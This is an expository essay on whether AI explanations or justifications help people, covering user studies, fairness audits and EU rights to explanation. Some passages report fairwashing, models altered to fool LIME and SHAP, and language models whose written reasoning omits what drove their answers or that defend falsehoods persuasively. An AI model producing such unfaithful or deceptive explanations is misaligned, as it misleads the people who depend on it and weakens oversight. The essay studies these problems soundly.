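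One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage showing how sure it was. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually highlighting on the words that LIME had identified as most influential. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Those who saw LIME's highlights as well were right 88% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the other two tasks, the AI's help was also useful, but the explanations added no detectable benefit.

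On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's table. The average doesn't show these opposite effects. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes about books obvious and may have learned to be wary of it.

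The team tried to prevent over-reliance by also showing the case for the AI's second choice. In one version, they did this only when the AI was unsure of its answer. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

Of the three tasks, the law school questions most resemble the way people now use language models. In 2020 the team could find no automated method that wrote reasonable explanations for these questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it, and they did worse than people who had seen only the AI's confidence. A current language model can produce such an argument for almost any answer within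 seconds. The experiment did not involve a chatbot that people could question, but the danger it measured has probably become more common since then.

It also weakens the case for a system that gives a doctor reasons to doubt a more accurate system. In the tumour example, though, the doctor could check the objection against an old scan, whereas people answering a logic question could check the argument only by their own reasoning.

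Explanations might help specialists more than the public. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study by Wang and Yin that compared four forms of explanation. None helped people judge when to trust the AI in subjects they knew little about, but two helped modestly in subjects they knew better. Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses.

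### Trust in an unfair model

A presentation that looks thorough can increase people's trust in a discriminatory model, even though an explanation might be expected to help them notice the discrimination. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 80 people judged a discriminatory model that apparently predicted who would pass the American bar exam. On average, those who saw the fullest presentation rated their trust in the model at 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the most basic one. Those who saw an intermediate version gave it 20.1, which was not significantly different from either. A company could therefore use a thorough-looking presentation to win approval for a bad system.

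A more encouraging result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which found that explanations designed to address fairness made people's decisions fairer. In the study, 48 people decided whether to grant parole. Each decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and an explanation derived from a formal definition of fairness. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one arrangement. The study was small and its participants came from an online panel, so parole boards might not respond in the same way. Still, it suggests that the content of an explanation matters. These explanations addressed fairness directly, whereas a list of influential factors leaves the reader to work out whether the result is fair.

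### Seeing results instead of reasons

People who think a good record is enough would give users evidence of a system's performance instead of explanations. Ahn and colleagues compared these approaches in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events, including their ages, interests and ratings of each other, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate for the same couple and could revise their own. The AI had been correct on about 79% of the cases it was not trained on.

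The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. Two groups saw no explanation. Two saw a bar chart, made with SHAP, of the factors that had the most influence on the model overall, and two saw a chart made with LIME for the specific couple they were judging. One of the two groups in each condition also learned after every case whether the couple had gone on a second date.

To measure trust, the team looked at how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

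weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Suppose someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 80%. If she changes her estimate to 60%, she has moved halfway, and the weight is (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5. If she goes to 90%, beyond the AI's estimate, the weight is 1.25. If she drops to 30%, away from the AI's estimate, it is −0.25.

Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations raised it by only about 0.1 to 0.15, and one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. That result depended on which initial answers the researchers excluded for being too close to the AI's estimate. The data don't rule out a modest effect of explanations on trust, but the effect of outcomes was larger and more consistent.

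Neither explanations nor learning the outcomes made people much more accurate. Learning the outcomes reduced their errors in the first experiment, but the reduction in the second was smaller and not significant. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment. Ahn and colleagues think learning the outcomes made people react to the AI's estimates in more extreme ways. The share of answers that went beyond the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the AI and then found that their own first guess had been better tended to trust it much less in the next few cases, and often went against it.

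This behaviour is understandable but unwise, because a few results show little about how good a system is. A model that is right 79% of the time still has about a one in seven chance of getting at least four of ten cases wrong. Someone who sees those mistakes may give up on a model that is more accurate than she is. Ahn and colleagues therefore tested a weak form of evidence about performance. A radiologist who reads the results of the Swedish screening trial, which included more than 100,000 women, has far better grounds for deciding how much to rely on the software.

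Some people can't get this kind of feedback. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Its officers could therefore notice the system's bad approvals but not its bad rejections. After a run of defaults, they might become too cautious and get no feedback that would correct them.

### What people say they want

Most of these experiments measured what people did. Explanations get more support when researchers ask people what they want. MYCIN's developers found this with physicians, and *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), an interview study, found it with members of the public. Its participants thought explanations would let people detect errors. Some expected doctors to learn from the explanations, and worried that medical progress would slow if an AI diagnosed strokes without giving reasons. Others saw an explanation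 as a sign of respect, and some described themselves as people who need explanations. Participants also gave reasons for doing without an explanation, such as already knowing why the decision was made.

Experiments can test the hope that explanations help people detect errors, and the results for apartments, beer reviews and law school questions count against it. But explanations can also meet a wish for respect. If an applicant feels respected because the bank explained its refusal, the bank has given her something she values, even if the explanation doesn't help anyone make a better decision.

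It is also easy to say yes to an explanation when getting one requires no trade-off. A patient may sincerely want an explanation and still choose Hinton's AI surgeon over a human surgeon who can explain herself. To find out how much explanations matter to the patient, researchers would have to ask how much accuracy the patient would give up for one. The answer might be different for a loan than for an operation.

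People are not always good judges of which explanations help them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) asked people to make decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some of its explanations used examples and others used general rules. Bansal and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people may prefer one kind of explanation but make better decisions with another. They found a similar pattern in their own survey. On the beer reviews, 57% of people who saw only the AI's confidence said its assistance was useful, compared with 70% of people who saw highlights chosen by one of the researchers, with a counter-argument highlighted when the AI was unsure. The people who saw the highlights were not significantly more accurate. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which they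 liked could easily pick ones that help them less.

### Giving people reasons for the decision

If explanations of how a model works do little to help people, justifications might do more, and some professionals already seem to look for them. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Jansen Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) discusses CheXplain, a tool that helps physicians understand an AI's reading of a chest X-ray. Its developers found that physicians often wanted information from outside the image, such as how common a disease is or what a similar X-ray from another patient looks like. The physicians wanted reasons to believe the diagnosis and to defend it to colleagues, which a map of the pixels that influenced the AI would not give them.

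*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a survey of 4,250 people in Germany, is the closest thing to an experiment on justifying decisions to the people they affect. Participants read about three decisions by public authorities, on a refugee's request to move to another city, a child's place in daycare and a student's admission to a master's programme, and then read the authority's letter. In some versions an official had signed the letter, and in others it said the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied the reasons given, and asked participants to rate the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7.

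The table gives the rise in the fairness rating compared with a letter that only announced the decision.

| Reasons in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision follows the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and a change that could have reversed the decision | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria and how they applied to this case | 0.82 | 1.22 |

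In the daycare example, the most effective kind of letter told the mother that places depended on the capacity of the centres she had chosen, and that those centres were full. People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones throughout, but the gap was about half a point or more when the letter gave no case-specific reasons, and only about 0.2 points when it gave them.

So reasons about the individual case make a decision seem fairer, particularly when a machine has made it. But the reference to "applicable regulations" also raised the ratings, although it didn't explain the decision. When an official made the university decision, letters with this reference were rated higher than letters listing the actual criteria, and about as high as letters giving reasons specific to the student. The decision was the same in every letter, so a higher rating can't mean that the decision was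 fairer. An authority that wanted fewer complaints could use this result to justify sending polite letters that don't explain its decisions.

The participants were also judging other people's cases. A mother who has just lost a daycare place might examine the reasons more closely than someone filling in a survey, or she might be too upset for any letter to help. Even the fullest letters applied the criteria without defending them. For example, they didn't explain why the authority gave priority to care close to home, so they would be incomplete under some of the definitions of justification above.

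Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in their position paper *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want people to receive that missing part, the goals and values behind a system. They sketch two examples for software that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm a jobseeker, and the other lists the ethical principles the agency had given for the system. They did not test the designs on jobseekers, and they describe the design of such justifications as "comparably unexplored".

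In a project by Lee and colleagues, people from a local community helped design a system for distributing donated food. Those affected could choose which values the system should prioritize, such as recipients' income or travel time. Taking part made them more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation somewhere else. But they had helped set the priorities as well as learning what they were, so the result doesn't show that a letter describing somebody else's priorities would have the same effect.

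Kolářová and Schmude also warn that an organisation can write a justification that satisfies its readers without telling them the truth about the system. Researchers could test whether justifications do more than reassure people by using letters about both correct and mistaken refusals and seeing which ones the recipients challenge. A good justification would lead more people to contest mistaken refusals without encouraging appeals against correct ones. Kolářová and Schmude say that how to measure a successful challenge is still an open question.

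## Can a decision be justified without knowing how it was made?

A decision can often be justified without knowing how it was made. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant could not afford the repayments, the refusal is sound as long as the figures and the limit are sound, however the model reached its recommendation. But a decision with a good reason can still be part of a bad pattern that only shows across many decisions, and some rules forbid people to decide on certain grounds even when better grounds were available. In those cases somebody has to find out what the decision depended on, although this may not require understanding the model.

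### What an appeal court examines

Babic and colleagues think people should treat AI decisions the way American appeal judges treat a trial judge's ruling, by reviewing the stated reasons and not the psychology behind them. An appeal court normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and doesn't substitute its own view of whether a witness was believable. It looks for legal errors and checks whether the reasons are sound. Several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same ruling, so the court doesn't need to know which one the judge actually followed. Psychological research also suggests that the judge's real reasons may not be apparent from her written opinion, and that she may not know them herself. Babic and colleagues add that a complete list of what influenced her would have little value.

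A full account of a network's calculations can be just as unhelpful. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has 10 layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. It explains that programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and it lets her watch the network process her own data. She points to one unit with an output of 13,483 and asks what that number means for her creditworthiness. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself. Lucie has seen how the network calculated her score but still can't tell whether the refusal was right.

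But Lucie also wants to know what in her history counted against her. It might have been her low income, her late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can't tell her this either. Her income and late payments are at least relevant to whether she would repay, but refusing her because she follows fans of French film would be hard to defend. So she has good reason to care which facts about her led to the refusal, even though she has no use for the calculations.

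The comparison with courts is also weaker for facts than for law. Appeal judges can accept a trial court's findings because the trial had its own safeguards, such as each side's right to question the other's witnesses. They would be unlikely to accept the findings if they learned that the judge had tossed a coin to decide which witnesses to believe. A model's estimate that a borrower has an 80% chance of defaulting is also a finding of fact, but it was made without a trial's safeguards. The bank therefore needs another reason to trust it, such as the model's good record on similar cases.

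### The right treatment for an odd reason

Some defenders of justification go further and argue that facts about how a model works can lead people away from the right decision. Suppose a patient called Dave has late-stage cancer and only a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, with some chance of remission, but they would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Food is central to Dave's community, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, which would relieve his symptoms without treating the cancer, and one factor in its recommendation is his ethnic group.

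If Dave and Susan learn only what the system relied on, they will know that his ethnicity counted against chemotherapy. They might well reject the recommendation, and Dave would then get the wrong treatment. Suppose instead that someone tells Susan that chemotherapy would take away what Dave values most. She had typed his background into the notes herself but overlooked it when she weighed the options. She had not noticed the omission when she rechecked her reasoning, and knowing the system's excellent record would not have helped her find it.

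This is convincing about what Dave needs to hear to choose. But the example assumes that palliative care is right for him, which Susan can't know in advance. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients from his community would choose palliative care and 30 would choose chemotherapy. A system that relied on ethnicity would give all 100 the same advice, and an argument about the importance of food would sound equally good each time. Susan can find out what Dave wants only by asking him. Learning that the recommendation relied on his ethnicity would give her a reason to ask, because it would suggest that the system had inferred his wishes from other people's.

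Dave might also change his mind about treatment if he learned that his ethnicity had played a part. Those who use the example reply that this would be as arbitrary as changing his mind because of a coin toss, and that when people are likely to react irrationally to information, that is a reason to withhold it. But a hospital has reason to hesitate before withholding it. Dave could reasonably object to receiving advice based on his ethnic group, even if the advice happened to suit him, and he couldn't object if he didn't know.

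### Two thresholds

A loan case is harder for defenders of justification. Sam, who is Black, has a credit score of 680. The bank refuses him a loan, writing that people with his income need 720. But its model requires only about 660 from white applicants in similar circumstances, and the letters to those it refuses cite that figure. A bank could reasonably apply either threshold to everyone in those circumstances, depending on how cautious it is, so a loan officer who sees one file at a time finds each letter acceptable. She would have to compare letters to discover that Sam would have got the loan if he had been white.

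In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look as if it respected ethical values. They searched by computer for short lists of rules that closely imitated an unfair model's decisions but looked considerably fairer, and they found such lists for models trained on real data. Slack and colleagues altered a model to fool LIME and SHAP, but a company using fairwashing would not need to change its model. It could choose the most flattering of several accounts that fitted the decisions. Later work on language models suggests that something similar could happen unintentionally, since a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer.

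Defenders of justification agree that Sam's bank treats him unjustly, but they want auditors to compare many of the bank's decisions rather than inspect the model. The auditors would check that the stated reasons are reasonable, that the bank applies them consistently, and that its decisions follow from them. An explanation of why the bank refused Sam might truthfully show that his credit score counted against him, but it wouldn't show how the bank treats other people.

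More controversially, they also doubt that a readable model would settle the matter. Because of past injustice, Black and white Americans differ on average in how they save and invest, even when their incomes and education are similar. A model can't measure all the effects of that history separately, so it may predict repayment better if it uses race, or a stand-in such as a name or area code. On this view, finding race in the formula would not prove that the procedure for estimating who will repay is unfair, although its results might still be unjust. Hadfield, by contrast, includes race among the grounds that the law rules out, and she makes no exception for lenders whose estimates would improve if they used it. For anyone who agrees with her, finding race in a readable formula would be enough to condemn the model.

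### What an audit can find

Sam's case would be easy for an auditor with the right records. Suppose she finds ten applicants with similar incomes and scores between 660 and 720, five of them Black and five white, and the bank has refused exactly the five who are Black. There are 252 ways to choose five people from ten, so if the bank had chosen at random, the chance of this result would be

1 / 252 = 0.4%

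Ten files are enough for a strong suspicion here because the two thresholds are far apart and the auditor knew whom to compare.

Some decisions have no similar cases to compare them with. A city might use a model to choose a contractor for the only bridge it will build in decades. An auditor can't look for a pattern in one decision, but she can create comparisons by rerunning the model with, for example, the names of two bidders swapped. She needs access to the model to do this, but she doesn't need to understand how it works.

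Discrimination against small groups is harder to detect. If one applicant in 10,000 belongs to a small religious minority, a bank with 50,000 applicants will have about five of them, and perhaps only one whose score falls between two thresholds. The bank's records could not show whether it refused her because of her religion. Rerunning the model might, but the auditor would have to know which details indicate her religion, perhaps her surname or a monthly donation to a particular charity.

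An auditor may not know to look for a hidden criterion. Defenders of justification imagine a bank whose letters cite a threshold of 700 for everybody, while its model secretly uses 710 for Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. They think the bank's decisions are fair, because the loan officer has made the same decisions for the same reasons as she would have without the model. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applied, the letter would have to either say that 705 was too low or misstate his score. The loan officer could spot either error and grant the loan.

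But the letter could also give a different reason. Most loan files contain something that a bank might reasonably dislike, such as a recent change of job, and she would find no error in a letter that cited it. She would have to compare this applicant with others who had recently changed jobs, which she would do only if she already suspected something. A list of what influenced the model could show her which comparison to make, if the list were faithful.

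Auditors can also miss problems by looking only at totals. Babic and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats the sickest patients, finds that this has produced a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. If it treats 80 white and 20 Black patients under the old policy, then 20 white and 80 Black patients under the new one, the totals are 100 of each and its record looks balanced. Patients could still object that the clinic changed the rules halfway through, and Babic and colleagues think it should at least disclose the change and give a reason. To notice the change, an auditor would have to compare the clinic's stated reasons over time as well as its results.

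### Rules about how people decide

An appeal court does consider why a judge ruled as she did if there is evidence that she took a bribe. Babic and colleagues accept this in a footnote but describe such exceptions as extreme. Few people would expect the losing side to accept a bribed judge's ruling, even if it was correct in law, her written reasons were excellent, and an honest judge would have ruled the same way.

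Hadfield makes a similar concession when she says that causes matter if a rule governs how people may make the decision. How much she concedes depends on how many rules are like this. A rule is of this kind if a decision could break it even though an honest person following the proper procedure would have reached the same result. If a lender limits debts to 45% of income, refusing an applicant whose debts are at 48% complies with that limit, whatever produced the refusal. But a refusal by a loan officer who was waiting for a bribe is improper even if the applicant's debts were too high.

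| Rule | Can a refusal break it when the applicant's finances are a good reason to refuse? | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| No loans that take debts above 45% of income | No | Her debts and income |
| No refusals because of race | Yes | Whether race, or a detail that reveals it, changed the result |
| No bribes | Yes | Whether the loan officer asked for or took money |
| Judge each application on its merits | Yes | Whether the result depended on the facts in her application |

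Most of the grounds that Hadfield herself calls invalid, such as the lost poker game, are invalid because of how the lender decided. She also says patients want to know that their doctor considered the facts carefully and didn't discount their pain out of racism or cruelty, which is again about how the doctor decided.

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes Herbert, a human resources manager who rules out an applicant, April, because she is a Black woman. He has discriminated against her even if another candidate was better qualified. Górski cites an EU directive that requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A bank whose model relied on an applicant's friends on social media would seem to break this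 rule, even if her debts were reason enough to refuse her.

It is hard to say what share of rules depend on what caused a decision. Limits on debt, speed or the dose of a drug do not. But people who have lost a job or been denied a loan often suspect discrimination, corruption or arbitrary treatment, and the rules against all of these do depend on causes. So "extreme" seems the wrong word for the exception, at least in the cases people are most likely to dispute.

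Even so, these rules mostly concern which facts affected the result, and an auditor can often find this out by changing a fact and rerunning the model. No rule of this kind would require anyone to interpret the number 13,483 in Lucie's network. A bank may need to know which facts its model relied on, but not how the model turned them into a score.

### Actual grounds as evidence

Knowing a system's actual grounds may also help people judge whether its decision is right, and who is to blame if it is not. Suppose Herbert's company replaces him with a fully automated system, which ranks April last because of her race and gender. There may be nobody to blame, since no person excluded her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues argue that closing it often requires a person to make the final decision with an explanation of the system's recommendation. If Herbert follows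 the ranking without knowing its grounds, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. If he knows the grounds, other people can fairly blame him for accepting bad ones, and the prospect of blame gives him a reason to be careful.

Defenders of justification reply that a justification helps people judge whether a recommendation is correct, and that people who can judge this are better able to take responsibility. Suppose the system's justification is that April has managed fewer people than the other candidates. Herbert can check whether this is true, decide whether it is a good reason, and answer for that judgement. But he still can't tell whether the system would have counted this against a white man.

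Baum and colleagues also mention that a recommendation can be the best one possible given the system's information, but terrible given that information together with what else the person knows. For example, a system might recommend a high dose of a drug because a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are working well. The doctor has heard that the laboratory mixed up some samples that morning. Unless she knows that the recommendation depends on the blood test, she may not see that the mix-up matters.

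A justification would alert the doctor if it mentioned the patient's kidneys, but a program that looked for the most persuasive argument might cite the patient's weight and the severity of the infection instead. If that argument proved by itself that the dose was right, she would not need to know about the test. Medical arguments are rarely so conclusive, and she would probably accept this one partly because the system is usually right. That record is a poor guide when an input is wrong, so as long as she partly relies on it, she has a reason to know what the recommendation depended on.

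*Critical Engagement* argues more generally for transparency in medicine. It claims that doctors can assess a transparent model's reasons and revise their own judgements in response, much as they would with a human colleague. This should work well when the model relies on features a doctor can argue about, such as the shape of a tumour. It works less well in Dave's case, because his ethnicity is not itself a reason for palliative care. It also requires explanations that are faithful to the model, which are hard to get for the most complex systems.

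In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) question whether a doctor who relies on an opaque system knows that its answer is right, even when she has good evidence that the system is reliable. Their argument uses a condition philosophers call safety. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. If someone looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the correct time, their belief about the time is true but not safe.

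The model that read the scanner's mark could put a doctor in the same position. Suppose her patient is ill and the scan carries the mark. The model reports disease, its test record gives her good reason to believe it, and her belief is true. But she would have believed the same thing about a healthy patient whose scan carried the mark, so she could easily have been wrong. If knowledge requires safety, as Schmidt and colleagues assume, she doesn't know that her patient is ill.

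This example shows why a good record may not give a doctor knowledge, but it doesn't show that she needs an explanation. Whether her belief is safe seems to depend on what the model responds to, not on whether she understands it. If the model responds to the disease itself, her belief may be safe even though she can't say how the model works. An explanation could help her find out whether it does, and so could a test at another hospital. A justification could point to signs of disease that she can see for herself, which would give her grounds for her belief that don't depend on the model.

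A mismatch between the stated reasons and the actual grounds can also waste an applicant's time and money. Suppose a bank's letter says that her debts are too high, which is true and a good reason to refuse, but the model's recommendation was based on how often she had moved house. She pays off her debts and applies again, and the model recommends refusal again. Defenders of justification answer that she has to satisfy the loan officer, not the model, and that the officer would now find no good reason to refuse her. That is right if the officer is willing to overrule the model. If the officer nearly always follows it, she will probably be refused again, because the letter gave a good reason for the first refusal but misled her about what she needed to change.

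### Who should write the justification?

Babic and colleagues want people to write justifications, at least for now. Whoever justifies a clinic's waiting list has to choose between principles, such as treating the sickest patients first or treating those who would benefit most. Babic and colleagues argue that facts alone can't determine this choice, and that machines are better at retrieving facts than at deciding between competing values. The majority can be wrong, so a model trained on what most people prefer could be wrong too. The Moral Machine project collected preferences of this kind by asking people whom a self-driving car should save. Babic and colleagues would instead have people deliberate, adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The philosopher John Rawls made this method, reflective equilibrium, well known.

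This is a good reason for people to choose the principles, but it doesn't show that they must write every letter. Once a bank's managers have decided on a debt limit and can defend it, a simple program could apply the limit to thousands of applicants and state the reason for it each time.

Other philosophers would rely more on a second AI model. The main system makes a recommendation, and the second model, trained on relevant subjects including moral philosophy, writes an argument for that recommendation. The argument need not match how the main system reached its recommendation. A person then examines the argument and decides whether to accept the recommendation. Supporters expect this design to expose errors, because defending a wrong decision requires a mistake of fact or reasoning. They also cite evidence that language models invent more false information when asked to defend a falsehood.

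Sam's letter is a counterexample. It contains no mistake, since his score was below 720 and 720 is a reasonable threshold, but the bank treated him unjustly by using a different threshold for other people. A model required to justify every recommendation could produce such letters by citing whichever threshold makes each decision look right, even if nobody planned to deceive Sam. People also miss real mistakes. In the experiment with law school questions, competent arguments for wrong answers made participants less accurate.

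Górski thinks language models could in principle write justifications for credit decisions. He would give the model the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation methods, so that it could use evidence about what the scoring system had relied on. But he calls the result only "seemingly convincing". Specialists disagree about how well language models reason, and the models sometimes present false information as fact. He therefore suggests adding a layer of logical rules for the most common kinds of credit case, based on experts' knowledge of how the system works. This research is in progress, and he reports no results. He doesn't seem to want the model to work alone, since elsewhere in the paper he leaves it to a human operator to present technical findings in a form the applicant can act on.

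A layer of rules might solve Sam's problem. If the bank had to write its threshold into the rules, the language model could not cite 720 in one letter and 660 in another without contradicting them. But people would have to write the rules in advance, which was some of the work that went into expert systems such as MYCIN, and the rules would cover only common cases. A person might still have to decide what counts as a good reason to refuse a farmer who receives most of her income once a year, after the harvest.

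## What explanation or justification does the law require?

In both the European Union and the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit may have to tell them the real reasons, even if its model is accurate. Neither clearly requires the lender to justify those reasons. Regulators of medical software put more weight on evidence that a product works, and may allow its sale even if nobody can explain how it reaches its results.

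### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. CK asked the agency how it had reached that rating. It replied that it had given certain facts about her background "equal weighting" and sent her a score that apparently showed very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy protected everything else.

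CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then still request human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

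Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

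The Court of Justice also ruled on what the explanation must contain. An expert for the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a year of other people's scores, so that CK could check the explanation against them. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. It can't avoid this duty by pointing to the complexity of its system.

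The words "actually applied" effectively require the explanation to be faithful to the model. A company would not meet this requirement by sending a sensible argument for refusal that was unrelated to its model. The Court also suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency gave the operator a different result from the one it sent CK, it must explain the difference.

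A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. CK may therefore have to rely on an official to check parts of the explanation for her. Austria had a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this.

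### Which EU rights apply in December 2026?

The GDPR applies now, but this right covers only decisions a machine makes alone, which Tajouri and colleagues call relatively rare. A 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, loosened this limit. Górski reports that an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer who uses her own bank's model as one of several considerations may still be outside the rule.

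The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also covers her. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, give her point of view and request a review. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so she should have these rights in December. But a directive takes effect through national laws, and if her country is late in passing its law, she may struggle to enforce the directive against a private bank.

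Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, creates a further right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain "high-risk" systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". These systems are listed in Annex III of the Act and include those for recruitment, university admission and credit scoring. Most medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient usually can't use Article 86 to find out why a program diagnosed cancer.

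Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that other EU law provides the right. The directive does not cover mortgages, and the GDPR may not provide the right if a loan officer makes a real decision of her own. A refused mortgage applicant might therefore still need Article 86.

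It is uncertain whether she could use it in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027.

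Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list itself, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted to. The text supports both arguments, so a court may have to decide.

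### Does "explanation" include justification?

Górski argues that a right to an explanation protects no one unless it includes a legal justification. A bank that sends an applicant only a list of weights, or a statement that it used AI, may formally comply while leaving her no better off. He calls this "regulatory fiction".

He also relies on the wording of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. He therefore thinks a description of the model can't be enough. And since a consumer may give her view of the decision, she needs arguments that she can answer. The Berlin data protection authority has taken a similar position, requiring a justification when automated processing is involved.

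Other authorities have asked for much less. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company only had to disclose the weights its system used across all cases, not how they affected the person who asked. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the SCHUFA case, however, an adviser to the Court of Justice wanted both kinds of information disclosed.

Tajouri and colleagues read EU law more narrowly than Górski. They find that the GDPR contains no explicit duty to justify decisions. The AI Act mentions accountability, which is closely related to justification, but it doesn't explicitly require justification either. They regard this as a gap in the law, whereas Górski would fill it by interpretation.

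The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which Górski doesn't discuss, gives each side some support. The Court of Justice ties the right to the person's ability to contest the decision and says she must be able to understand the reasons for it, which fits Górski's argument about purpose. But a bank could tell an applicant whose debts would be 48% of her income that it would have accepted her at 45%. This could satisfy the Court's suggestion about explaining how different data would have changed the result, even though the bank hasn't said why 45% is a sensible limit. The narrower reading therefore seems a safer account of what courts can currently enforce, while Górski makes a good case for what the law should require.

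### Can technical explanations do the work of legal reasons?

Even an undisputed right to reasons would be of little use if nobody could supply suitable ones. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask why the law makes people give reasons and whether explanations from AI systems can serve the same purposes. They find four purposes:

- improving the decision, because someone who must defend it will take more care
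- helping the person affected to contest it
- respecting both people as capable of reasoning
- strengthening the authority of whoever decides

They argue that AI explanations fail or are unsuitable for all but the last. A judge may think harder if she knows that colleagues will read her reasons, but a credit model has no such concern for its reputation. A refused applicant may not understand a chart of influential factors, and the chart may be only a clue to what the model did. They also question whether a machine can show respect for anyone.

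Explanations may be too effective at strengthening authority. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to comply with a computer's request when it includes even an empty justification. They conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

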